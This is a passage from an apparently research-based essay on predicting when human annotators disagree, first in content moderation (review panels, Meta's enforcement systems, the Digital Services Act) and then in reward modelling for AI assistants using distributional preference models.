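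Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset creators choose one of these aims. They warn that labels collected without a clear choice neither capture people's beliefs properly nor reflect one standard consistently. Geiger and colleagues found that papers varied widely in whether they reported the labelers' instructions and training, so a platform that trains on public data may be unable to tell what its labels represent.

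*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes ambiguity as an interaction between an input and the annotation guidelines. A disagreement score therefore applies to an input under particular guidelines, and can become outdated when they change, even if the input and the annotators stay the same. The paper also notes that annotators' understanding of a task develops as they work, so their early and late labels may follow different standards.

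### Other raters, platforms and years

A predictor trained on one group's labels may not work for another group. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites research in which African American and LGBTQ annotators rated comments as more toxic than a control group did. According to the paper, it is also unclear whether the same data would produce as much disagreement in a different year or among trained experts.

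*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) compared ratings of arguments by experts, novices and crowd workers. Even a model that perfectly predicted one group's ratings would make errors when predicting another's, because the groups rated arguments differently. The rating distributions differed most between groups whose average ratings were relatively close.

Suppose all experts rate an argument 3 out of 5, while half of the crowd workers rate it 1 and half rate it 5. Both averages are 3. A platform that compared only averages would conclude that a model of the experts' ratings also worked for the crowd, even though the model would predict no disagreement on an argument that completely divided the crowd.

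Information about the annotators may help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained sentiment models on tweets and tested them on blog posts about ageing. A model that used details such as annotators' age and the region where they grew up was substantially more accurate than one that pooled everyone's labels. But the model predicted labels, and predicting labels better doesn't guarantee ranking inputs better by disagreement. Demographic details also barely helped with new annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' work.

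Models also tend to be least accurate for the people who disagree most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) measured how much each annotator differed from others in the same dataset. An increase of one standard deviation in that measure was associated with an increase in mean squared error of more than 2% of the squared rating range, or more than 200 on a scale from 0 to 100. These annotators might hold unusual views that models have not learned, or they might label carelessly, since random labels are unusual and impossible to predict. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

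Models may underestimate disagreement when dissenters' labels are hard to predict. Zhang and Çöltekin found that their models often did this on texts where annotators took opposite sides, which are probably the ones a platform would most want to escalate.

A predictor can also fail when the task changes, as Yadav's sub-questions did on hate speech. These results don't establish whether a score would remain valid in another language or a few years later. A platform could test this cheaply by having two current annotators label each of 200 high-scoring and 200 low-scoring comments. In each group, the share of comments on which the two labels differ is an unbiased estimate of disagreement. If the rates were 30% and 15%, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, so the test would probably detect it.

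### Whether a noisy score is good enough for triage

A noisy score can still help decide which comments deserve more attention. Random errors in small panels partly cancel out when a model learns from thousands of similar comments. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, argue from simulations that a model's performance can exceed the agreement between its annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin, whose predictions correlated only moderately with the observed variance, still suggest using such predictions to assign more annotators to texts likely to divide people and fewer to the rest.

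A second round of labels can help in the earlier example of 1,100 comments, where panels of three split on 75 comments that divide the population evenly and 270 that divide it nine to one. Suppose five new people label each of these 345 comments, and the platform escalates those with at least two votes on each side. It would escalate about 47 of the evenly split comments and 22 of the others, which raises the evenly split share from 22% to 68% but requires 1,725 more labels. The second round also drops 28 evenly split comments, and it excludes the 25 on which the first panel agreed.

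This works because the errors in the new labels are independent of those in the old ones. But more labels do not correct a mistake that every panel shares. If the instructions never mention reclaimed slurs, another million labels under the same instructions will only train the model to predict more precisely where annotators had to guess. Second-round annotators should therefore see the whole thread and follow the platform's current policy. If they still split, the comment is more likely to be contested. If they agree, the earlier split may have come from chance, missing context or a gap in the old instructions, and the platform can correct its training data before retraining the model.

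## Whether human review settles contested moderation cases

Moderators disagree about some comments even when they have read the whole thread and know the current policy. Suppose 60% of a platform's moderators would remove such a comment and 40% would leave it up. If the platform sends it to one of them, the decision depends on who gets the case. A second moderator would reach the opposite decision 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single review produces a decision but doesn't show that it was right.

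People who favour human review can reply that somebody has to decide, and that a person with recognised authority can be held accountable for the decision, unlike a classifier. They can also replace the single reviewer with a panel, whose verdicts should vary less. Or they can accept that votes will never settle a recurring dispute, and use the disputed cases to write a clearer policy.

### What a panel adds

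If three moderators vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting to remove a comment, the probability that at least two vote to remove it and it comes down is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With five moderators and a majority vote, it is about 68%.

| Share who would remove the comment | One reviewer | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
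| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

If p is the share of moderators on the majority side, a panel of three is more likely than a single reviewer to reach the majority's verdict, by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The gain is zero at an even split and about five percentage points at six to four. It peaks at just under ten points when about 79% of moderators agree, then shrinks because a single reviewer seldom goes against a large majority. Panels therefore improve consistency least on near-even splits, which have the highest disagreement scores, and on comments that hardly anyone disputes. To reach the majority's verdict 95% of the time on a six-to-four comment, a platform would need a panel of about 65 people.

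These figures assume that panel members vote without talking to each other. Discussion could make a panel more consistent, if a member points out part of the policy that others missed, or less consistent, if the first speaker sways the rest. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested this by changing people's pseudonyms so that a group could meet again without its members realising they had already worked together. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, they concluded that trust in groups is justified only when the groups deliberate. A panel that only votes may therefore lose much of the benefit of using a panel.

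### Choosing which cases go to a panel

*Venire* cites two earlier audits in which moderators reviewed comments from large Reddit forums. Two moderators disagreed on 13% of 134 comments in one audit and 23% of 222 in the other. The new labels disagreed with moderators' original decisions at rates of 26% and 28%, respectively. Teams may not notice these disagreements, since each case normally gets one decision and other moderators rarely review it.

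*Venire* describes a system that adds panels of moderators to Reddit's existing queue. Its language model takes a comment and a code for one moderator, and predicts that moderator's vote. Repeating this for the whole team gives the predicted share who would remove the comment and the chance that two of them would disagree. The researchers could not train the model directly on disagreement because moderation logs seldom contain more than one decision per case. A case sent to a panel stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and moderators cannot see how others voted before casting their own votes.

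#### Why ranking by disagreement failed

The researchers first simulated panels on the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used, in which each comment has five ratings. One randomly chosen rater made the initial decision. If the comment went to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers measured consistency by how often the final decision matched the majority of all five raters.

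Sending the comments with the highest predicted disagreement to panels did not seem to improve consistency. It worked much better to send those with the largest gap between the initial decision and the predicted share of raters who would call the comment toxic. If the model predicted that 20% of raters would call a comment toxic, the gap was 0.8 for an initial decision of "toxic" and 0.2 for "not toxic". With this ranking, sending just over 30% of comments to panels was almost as consistent as sending all of them.

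Suppose 80% of moderators would keep a comment. If the first moderator on a three-person panel removes it, there is a 64% chance that the next two will both vote to keep it and reverse the decision. If the first moderator keeps it, the chance of a reversal is only 4%. Nearly all the benefit comes from cases where the first decision was unusual. If only 60% of moderators would keep the comment, these figures are 36% and 16%, so the panel leaves most unusual decisions in place and overturns a fair number of typical ones.

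If a model correctly predicted the majority view on every comment that divides people eight to two, the platform could convene a panel only when the first decision went against that view. The majority view would then prevail 93% of the time, compared with 90% if every case went to a panel, and the platform would need only a fifth as many panels.

The design of the test probably exaggerates the benefit of a panel for comments with a clear majority. If the panel is three different people from the five who set the standard, it always reaches the majority verdict on a four-to-one comment, while a single rater does so 80% of the time. On a three-to-two comment, the panel does so 70% of the time and a single rater 60%. But even with independent panels drawn from a large population, the gain over a single rater would be twice as large when the population splits 80–20 as when it splits 60–40.

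Ranking by the gap also favours the predicted majority. A decision that agrees with the model's prediction tends to become final after one vote, while one that departs from it gets further review. Suppose the only deaf moderator on a team removes a joke about deaf people that her colleagues would keep. The system would recommend a panel, which would probably restore the joke. If a colleague had opened the case first, the system would not have recommended a panel and she would not have voted. The team becomes more consistent, but her objection has less effect. A platform that wants such objections to count must choose who sits on the panel, as Gordon and colleagues do with predicted votes in jury learning.

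The disagreement ranking was still better than random selection at finding cases where panel members voted differently, which is useful to a team that wants to discuss its disputes as well as settle them.

#### A harder test on a real rule

Toxicity is a vague category, so the researchers repeated the test with a rule from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Rule 2 bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. Crowd workers read condensed guidelines, answered practice questions and then applied the rule. The researchers trained the model on 3,280 comments with one label each, as in a real moderation log, and tested it on 200 comments with ten labels each.

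This time about 60% of comments had to go to panels before consistency approached that of universal panels. Each panel adds one or two decisions to the first, so the average comment needed 1.6 to 2.2 decisions, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 on the toxicity data. The saving on the Reddit rule was modest, since giving every comment a panel would take two to three decisions. The researchers did not test how much of the decline came from the smaller dataset, the single labels or the different task.

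Crowd workers also predicted whether six other people would reach a consensus of at least five to one, earning ten cents for each correct answer. They were right about 62% of the time, as was the "rater-blind" version of the model, which had no information about who the six people were. Neither did much better than a fixed guess. The published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the comments lacked a consensus, so always predicting consensus would have been right about 61% of the time. On the toxicity data, the same kind of model was 70% accurate, as a fixed guess would have been.

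A platform needs to rank cases by how likely reviewers are to disagree, so accuracy at one threshold understates what the model can do. The rater-blind model's AUROC was 0.63 on the Reddit rule and 0.69 on toxicity. Both scores are better than guessing, but too low to justify skipping a second reviewer just because the model predicts agreement.

### How moderators responded

The researchers interviewed eight Reddit moderators before building the final system. Six thought consistent decisions were desirable, and six thought the model could reveal disagreements they were missing. Five already asked colleagues for second opinions through channels such as Discord. Most still believed disagreements were rare in their own communities. They may have been right, since some worked in small teams or had simple rules, but moderators who never see their colleagues' cases can't easily tell how often they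 would disagree.

Five of the eight raised concerns about workload. One, who moderates a pregnancy support forum while holding a job and raising a child, said that building consensus is "not always worth the bang for the buck". Another suggested that senior moderators sometimes have enough goodwill to end an argument that a newer colleague could not, which is a reason for letting some decisions depend on who makes them.

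Six moderators, five of them from the first group, then used the system while thinking aloud. They acted as new r/ChangeMyView moderators and applied Rule 2 to real comments. All six started panels when they were unsure. One did so for a comment that called another user a Marxist, because only some people would take the word as an insult. Another wanted a panel whenever they disagreed with the commenter's politics, to guard against personal bias.

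Five moderators considered starting a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own decision, but only two said they would do so when it predicted that the team would be split. Their habits resembled the ranking that had worked better in the simulation. The disagreement prediction may be more useful for training new moderators, by showing them that a case is hard before they make an unpopular ruling.

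Some moderators also relied on the model in ways that could weaken the panels. Four used its agreement as a reason not to ask colleagues. Three said the predictions did not change their own view of a comment, but one of the six said he or she would probably follow the prediction when unsure if the model seemed certain. If several moderators do this, their votes are no longer independent. If everyone on a three-person panel follows the model, the panel adds nothing to a single automatic decision, although its unanimous vote looks like strong evidence.

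Hiding colleagues' votes does not prevent this, because moderators can still open the model's forecast of how those colleagues would vote. The platform could also hide the forecast until each moderator has voted. The study was too small to measure the effect, and it relied on people's own accounts of their reasons.

### Whether authority can settle a case

Courts regularly decide cases on which the public and even the judges disagree, and losing parties usually comply because they accept the court's right to decide. On a similar view of moderation, a decision doesn't have to match what most people would choose, and a platform should ask whether users have reason to accept its procedure. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) takes this position on language models, arguing that the main question is whether they make moderation more legitimate rather than more accurate.

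Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed US Facebook users posts with randomly assigned moderation decisions, and randomly attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. The researchers expected users to see panels and juries as the most legitimate. Users did rate expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms and juries, but whether they agreed with the decision affected their ratings more than who had made it.

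This is a problem for the argument from authority, because many people will disagree with any decision on a contested post. If a post divides users six to four, at least 40% will dislike the decision. An expert panel may reduce their resentment, but the experiment suggests that some will remain. The study measured reactions to single decisions in a survey, so it does not show whether an institution could earn more trust over years, as courts have.

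A reviewer's decision also needs reasons to be authoritative, and platforms do not always record them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a post that two human reviewers had wrongly removed under Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The policy made an exception for reporting on such groups, but Meta could not explain why both reviewers had failed to apply it, because the company did not require moderators to document their reasons beyond classifying the post.

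The case weakens the argument for relying on a single reviewer or on a panel that only votes. Two people agreed and both were wrong, and nobody could tell whether they had misunderstood the post, the exception or both. If reviewers gave a short written reason for their decision on a contested post, an appeal reviewer could see which part of the policy it depended on.

### When a clearer policy is the better answer

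A reviewer's decision settles one case, but the same dispute returns with the next similar comment. Suppose r/ChangeMyView receives 50 comments a month that call somebody a Marxist, and moderators split six to four over whether this is an insult. Three-person panels that stop after two matching votes would need an average of 2.48 votes per comment, or 124 a month, and about 35% of the comments would still get the minority's verdict. A rule that naming a political affiliation is not in itself an insult would reduce the work to one decision per comment and make most of the decisions the same.

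Three of the eight moderators in *Venire*'s first interviews said that discovering disagreements could lead to such changes. An additional panel vote can therefore help the team find which part of a rule needs work, even when it barely improves the verdict on a near-even case.

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed rules cut disagreement by about three-quarters, which suggests that such rules can work well. But Rule 2 already had detailed guidelines, and roughly 39% of the test comments still lacked a five-to-one consensus among the crowd workers. Moderators applying those guidelines have to identify "excessive passive-aggression", for example, and each has to decide how much is excessive. Experienced moderators might have agreed more often than the crowd workers did, but a written rule can also replace a dispute about one word with a dispute about another.

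A platform can go further and choose a default for unclear cases. Meta told the Oversight Board that, under the same policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, it removes content if the user's intention is ambiguous. It also said it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, to reduce subjectivity and bias. Reviewers then have to decide only whether a user made their purpose clear, which is probably easier to agree on than what the user meant. However, the platform also removes posts by people who meant no harm but didn't make that clear.

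Such a default makes decisions consistent but does not make users agree. If 40% of them think ambiguous posts should stay up, they will object to the rule instead of to individual reviewers. That is still an improvement in one respect, because users can argue about a published rule but not about which reviewer they happened to get.

### Which posts reach people on large platforms

Meta's public documents describe triggers for human review based on risk and likely error. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that automated systems might remove a post when a violation was nearly certain, and would prioritise less certain cases for human teams. In Meta's November 2024 description, three factors determine what people review first: how much harm the content could cause, how quickly it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

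This resembles escalation by expected cost, with reach as part of the cost. The documents also mention unclear sentiment, complex language and context as reasons for human review, but none describes predicting how much reviewers would disagree. Meta may make such predictions internally, and other platforms' practices may differ.

The closest disclosed system estimates uncertainty after reviewers have voted. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, which Facebook used to decide when a post needed another reviewer. CLARA estimates how often each reviewer mistakes one kind of content for another, combines the reviewers' votes with classifier scores, and requests more reviews if confidence in the result is too low. In one deployment, it used up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

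CLARA assumes that every post has a true label and that reviewers sometimes miss it. This works well when disagreement comes from tiredness or error, but on a contested post it can produce high confidence in one label even though moderators as a whole are divided. Suppose a simplified version assumes that each reviewer is right 90% of the time, starts with both labels equally likely, and stops when one label leads by two votes, which gives about 99% confidence. If moderators actually split six to four, it stops after just under four votes on average and chooses the minority's label 31% of the time, with the same 99% confidence.

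A real system would learn more realistic error rates and could use the classifier scores. Nguyen and colleagues also planned to account for difficult posts, where reviewers' mistakes tend to coincide. But as long as the model assumes one true label, it treats lasting disagreement between reviewers as one side's error. Learning to defer has a similar limitation, since it compares a reviewer's decision with a correct answer.

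#### The shift to language models

In 2025 and 2026, platforms were reducing the number of posts that human moderators reviewed. Meta announced in January 2025 that language models would give a second opinion on some content, and TikTok announced that August that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems (Bernard, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, 2025). In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta would cut back its use of outside moderation companies (*Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*).

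Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in the same month, says the company will let new AI systems lead enforcement only where they have consistently outperformed its existing methods in tests. People will continue to make high-risk or high-impact decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account. The document also reserves the most "nuanced" decisions for people, but doesn't explain how the system identifies them.

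The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says language models had replaced about half of human review requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The company says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. One employee said the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that oversight has not kept up with the change.

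These error rates reveal little about contested posts unless Meta's tests included several reviewers' votes on each post. The models also learn from reviewers' past decisions, so they can make one side's answer to an old dispute permanent. With fewer people voting on each kind of post, Meta would have fewer chances to notice the dispute.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

EU law guarantees human involvement mainly after a decision. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except most small businesses, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. Both the person whose content the platform restricted and anyone who reported it can complain. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not only by automated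 means.

The rule does not require a panel, and it does not clearly require a person to read each complaint. A 2024 article on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog argues that the word "supervision" allows staff to oversee the system at a higher level. On that reading, a contested post could go through both the original decision and the complaint without a moderator judging it. On a stricter reading, one person reviews each complaint, which has the same weakness as a single initial review.

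A complaint also changes the odds in favour of whoever makes it. For the post that 60% of moderators would remove, suppose a new moderator decides each complaint independently. If authors always complain about removals but nobody complains when a post stays up, the final chance of removal falls from 60% to 36%. If the people who reported the post also complain whenever it stays up, the chance returns to 60%. Letting both sides complain prevents systematic bias only if each is equally likely to contest a decision that goes against it.

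Article 15 requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. These figures could help identify contested areas of policy, but a reversal is not always a corrected mistake. In the example, an independent second moderator would reverse 40% of removals even if every moderator had read the post carefully. Platforms could distinguish such disagreements from mistakes by having several moderators review a random sample of reversed decisions.

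A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform. Users get an independent opinion and a reason to expect better explanations, but the process is far too slow for most posts, which people will have stopped reading by then.

### The costs of asking more people

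One moderator interviewed for *Venire* likewise said that if a panel takes three days to answer, the post is gone and the decision hardly matters. Another suggested using the panel for appeals, so that it can reverse a decision instead of delaying it. This suits posts that can be temporarily removed or left up with little harm. For a possible threat, the platform would need to act immediately and hold the panel afterwards, so the choice of temporary action matters as much as the eventual vote.

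Panels also need many more people at a large platform than on a Reddit forum. In its review of how Meta treats high-profile users, the Oversight Board reported that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million daily mistakes. If 1% of those attempts went to three-person panels, and moderators split six to four on them, the panels would require about 1.5 million more decisions a day than single review. At one minute per decision, that is roughly 3,100 additional eight-hour shifts a day.

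Each of those decisions also exposes someone to the post, and sending a violent or degrading image to a panel exposes two or three moderators instead of one. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues list sparing reviewers the most harmful material among the benefits of greater automation. They also warn that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which are common sources of disagreement. A platform could reserve panels for disputed wording and have one trained specialist review graphic material, unless the decision has serious consequences for the person who posted it.

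## Predicting when people disagree about which answer is better

Developers of AI assistants collect a different kind of label by showing people a prompt with two possible answers and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. When people are divided over two answers but the reward model scores one much higher, the assistant learns to suit only some of its users.

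### What an even split can mean

The standard reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). It predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead and 95% if A is three points ahead.

Suppose half of people favour A by three points and the other half favour B by three. Each group picks its favourite about 95% of the time, but overall, people pick A 50% of the time. A reward model that fits this overall rate gives the answers equal scores, as it would if nobody had a preference.

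| | Nobody has a preference | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for A | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a person chooses the same answer twice | 50% | 91% |
| Typical graded response | "About the same" | "Much better", for A or for B |

Asking more people to choose once between A and B does not reveal whether nobody has a preference or two equal groups have opposite ones. In both cases, each choice looks like a coin flip to anyone who does not know the person's group, so a thousand choices would show only a split of about 500 to 500. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, makes the same point about numerical ratings, that one rating per person cannot separate real disagreement from personal inconsistency. Lail sees no need to separate them, because collecting more labels reduces neither. But the difference matters to the assistant's users,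 because either answer will do if nobody has a preference, while either will disappoint half of them if they belong to two opposed groups.

Repeated choices and graded preferences separate the two cases, as the table shows. Comparisons with other answers can also help. If everyone scores a third answer, C, at 2 and A at 0, they choose A over C only 12% of the time. If half instead score A at 3 and half at −3, people choose A over C 37% of the time. A divisive answer loses less often to good answers and wins less often against bad ones than an answer with the same average score that everyone agrees on. A model can therefore learn something about disagreement from single choices if it sees enough different comparisons.

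### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this information to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. They study "hidden context", anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator is, so it is broader than the hidden information in Raghu and colleagues' theorem.

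They give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the value of an answer by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The information adds 3.2 points per user on average, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher.

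Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on random pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method using only people's choices between answers can always rank the answers by average benefit, because a choice does not show how much is at stake for the person who makes it.

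Their mean-and-variance model gives each answer a bell curve of scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a person prefers A is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A larger spread pulls the probability towards 50%. Their categorical model instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, so it can represent two opposed groups as two peaks.

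They measure hidden context across a dataset with the explained variance, r². This is the variance of the answers' mean scores, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within each answer's distribution. If the mean scores have a variance of 4 and the average variance within the distributions is 1, r² is 0.8, and hidden context accounts for the remaining 0.2.

They tested this on conversations where annotators had judged half of the answer pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The models trained on the combined data were not given the criterion used for each pair.

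| Training data | r², mean-and-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models had their lowest r² on the combined data, so the measure detected the conflict. But r² for the same helpfulness data was 0.89 with one model and 0.63 with the other, so an r² value means little unless it is compared with others from the same kind of model.

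The distributions were also useful without any escalation. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its distribution in the categorical model, which penalises answers that do very badly on one criterion. The rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

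### Why people prefer different answers

The conflict in that experiment came from two sets of instructions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of answers on which people disagreed under the same instructions. It used two datasets with prompts mostly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators compared each pair and could call an answer slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Its public version left out examples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored.

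A pair of answers counted as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides for 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers then read samples of divided pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair.

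| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length and format caused disagreement more often than anything resembling a moral or political dispute. Reviewers can do little to resolve a disagreement over length, since some users want 50 words and others want 350, but the assistant can ask the user or remember what they chose before. In a disagreement over errors, however, a careful check could settle who was right.

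Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than noise. Their evidence is incomplete because they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the same people to choose again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some recorded choices reflect no underlying preference, so a vote can split because people had to pick an answer.

In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. Under the assumptions of Gordon and colleagues' deconvolution, this means each choice had a 20% chance of going against the person's usual preference. At that rate, four people with identical preferences would still split on 59% of pairs. The figure for MultiPref is probably lower, because Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs with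 only slight preferences, which were less consistent in the repeat test. The repeat test also concerned how assistants use stored memories, so its rate may not apply to ordinary prompts. Still, a developer should ask some annotators to repeat their choices before treating every split as a difference in taste.

### How well reward models find divided pairs

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a small gap between a standard reward model's scores for two answers was a better sign that annotators considered the answers tied than that they disagreed about which was better. One model, trained on a single combined score per answer in HelpSteer2, scored the preferred answer 1.57 points higher on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.34 points higher where they were strongly divided, and 0.86 points higher where most called the pair a tie.

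Zhang and colleagues also trained mean-and-variance models, but on graded preferences. They treated a difference of less than 0.5 between the two answers' scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one, then trained the model to match the share of annotators who chose each rating. Graded preferences let the model distinguish pairs that most people consider tied from pairs that people disagree about, which a single choice between the answers does not. If the average difference is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of people will call the answers a tie. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, half of them for each answer.

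A pair counts as more likely to divide annotators if its two answers have close mean scores and large spreads. For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a model to predict the share of annotators who would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It flags answers by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The product is 0.09 if the model predicts 30% 1s and 30% 5s, and 0 if it predicts all 3s.

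| Reward model | AUROC for divided pairs, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on preferences, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Standard, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, single choices | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, graded preferences | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
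| Predicted shares of scores 1 to 5 | Not tested | 0.648 | Not tested | 65.9% |

The standard models did slightly worse than guessing, even when they learned from every annotator's label. The best distributional models did clearly better and lost little or no accuracy at predicting preferences. But even the model with the highest AUROC, 0.648, would raise many false alarms. Annotators were strongly divided on perhaps 55 to 75 of the 500 pairs in each test set, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The lead over standard models is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences between distributional models are uncertain. Ni and colleagues' trained model also did badly on preferences between chatbot answers.

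#### Whether the predicted spread has a fixed meaning

A mean-and-variance model can fit people's choices perfectly and still get the spread wrong. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Using one multiplier for the whole dataset would preserve a ranking by spread, but the multiplier could differ between prompts because people compare only answers to the same prompt. If a developer ranks prompts by spread to find the most divisive ones, the ranking could therefore be wrong.

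Fang and colleagues add two labels for each answer. One records whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. The shares of people who put the answer above each threshold are enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation of its quality. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above the low one and 16% above the high one, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 63% and 37%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 3.

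The proof assumes that the labels reflect people's varying opinions. In the experiments, however, Fang and colleagues derived both labels from a single score by another reward model or a language model. An answer therefore gets the same labels every time, so the labels don't directly show how much people differ over it. The main results are mixed, and they measure how well the models pick the better answer, not how well they find pairs people disagree about. For models trained on MultiPref, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 71.7% to as much as 82.1%. On another, two versions of the method scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the standard model's 59.3%.

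#### Several peaks and several models

A bell curve also misrepresents two opposed groups, because it puts most people near the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that ratings often form clusters, and that its model predicts distributions with several peaks more often for answers that divide people. The human ratings came from HelpSteer2, which has at most five ratings per answer, too few to show how opinions are distributed across a whole population.

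Another approach is to train several reward models that each pick a winner, then compare the share of models that pick answer A with the share of people who do. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), small groups of models matched human vote shares better than any single model, with little gain beyond about six models. However, a single model can predict only 0% or 100%, so it is easy to outperform. A three-to-three split among the models also doesn't show whether people hold opposing preferences or are indifferent.

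*ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between annotators to measure how strongly people prefer an answer. This works when weak preferences cause the disagreement, but when annotators form two opposed groups, agreement is at its lowest even though everyone has a strong preference.

### Sending comparisons to people or to models

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers. In *Hybrid Preferences*, the source of MultiPref, Miranda and colleagues propose learning which comparisons should go to people and which to a model. *RLTHF* (2025) describes one way to do this. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels identifies pairs that the language model probably got wrong. People label only those pairs, and the process repeats.

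This can save a lot of work if the difficult pairs have a right answer. But *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and model labelling, repeatedly found pairs so ambiguous or subjective that trained annotators could not confidently choose. A router therefore also needs to estimate whether the model lacks information or people disagree.

Lail, who works for the AI evaluation company Composo AI, tries to separate disagreement among people from uncertainty caused by having too few labels. A language model acting as a judge predicts how people's labels will divide, and a statistical model determines how many human labels that prediction counts as. Suppose it counts as five, and the judge predicts an even split on two items, one with no human labels and one with ten, split five to five. The combined prediction is 50% for both, so they have the same entropy. But the estimate for the unlabelled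 item rests on the equivalent of five labels and the other on 15, so Lail's method sends the unlabelled item to people.

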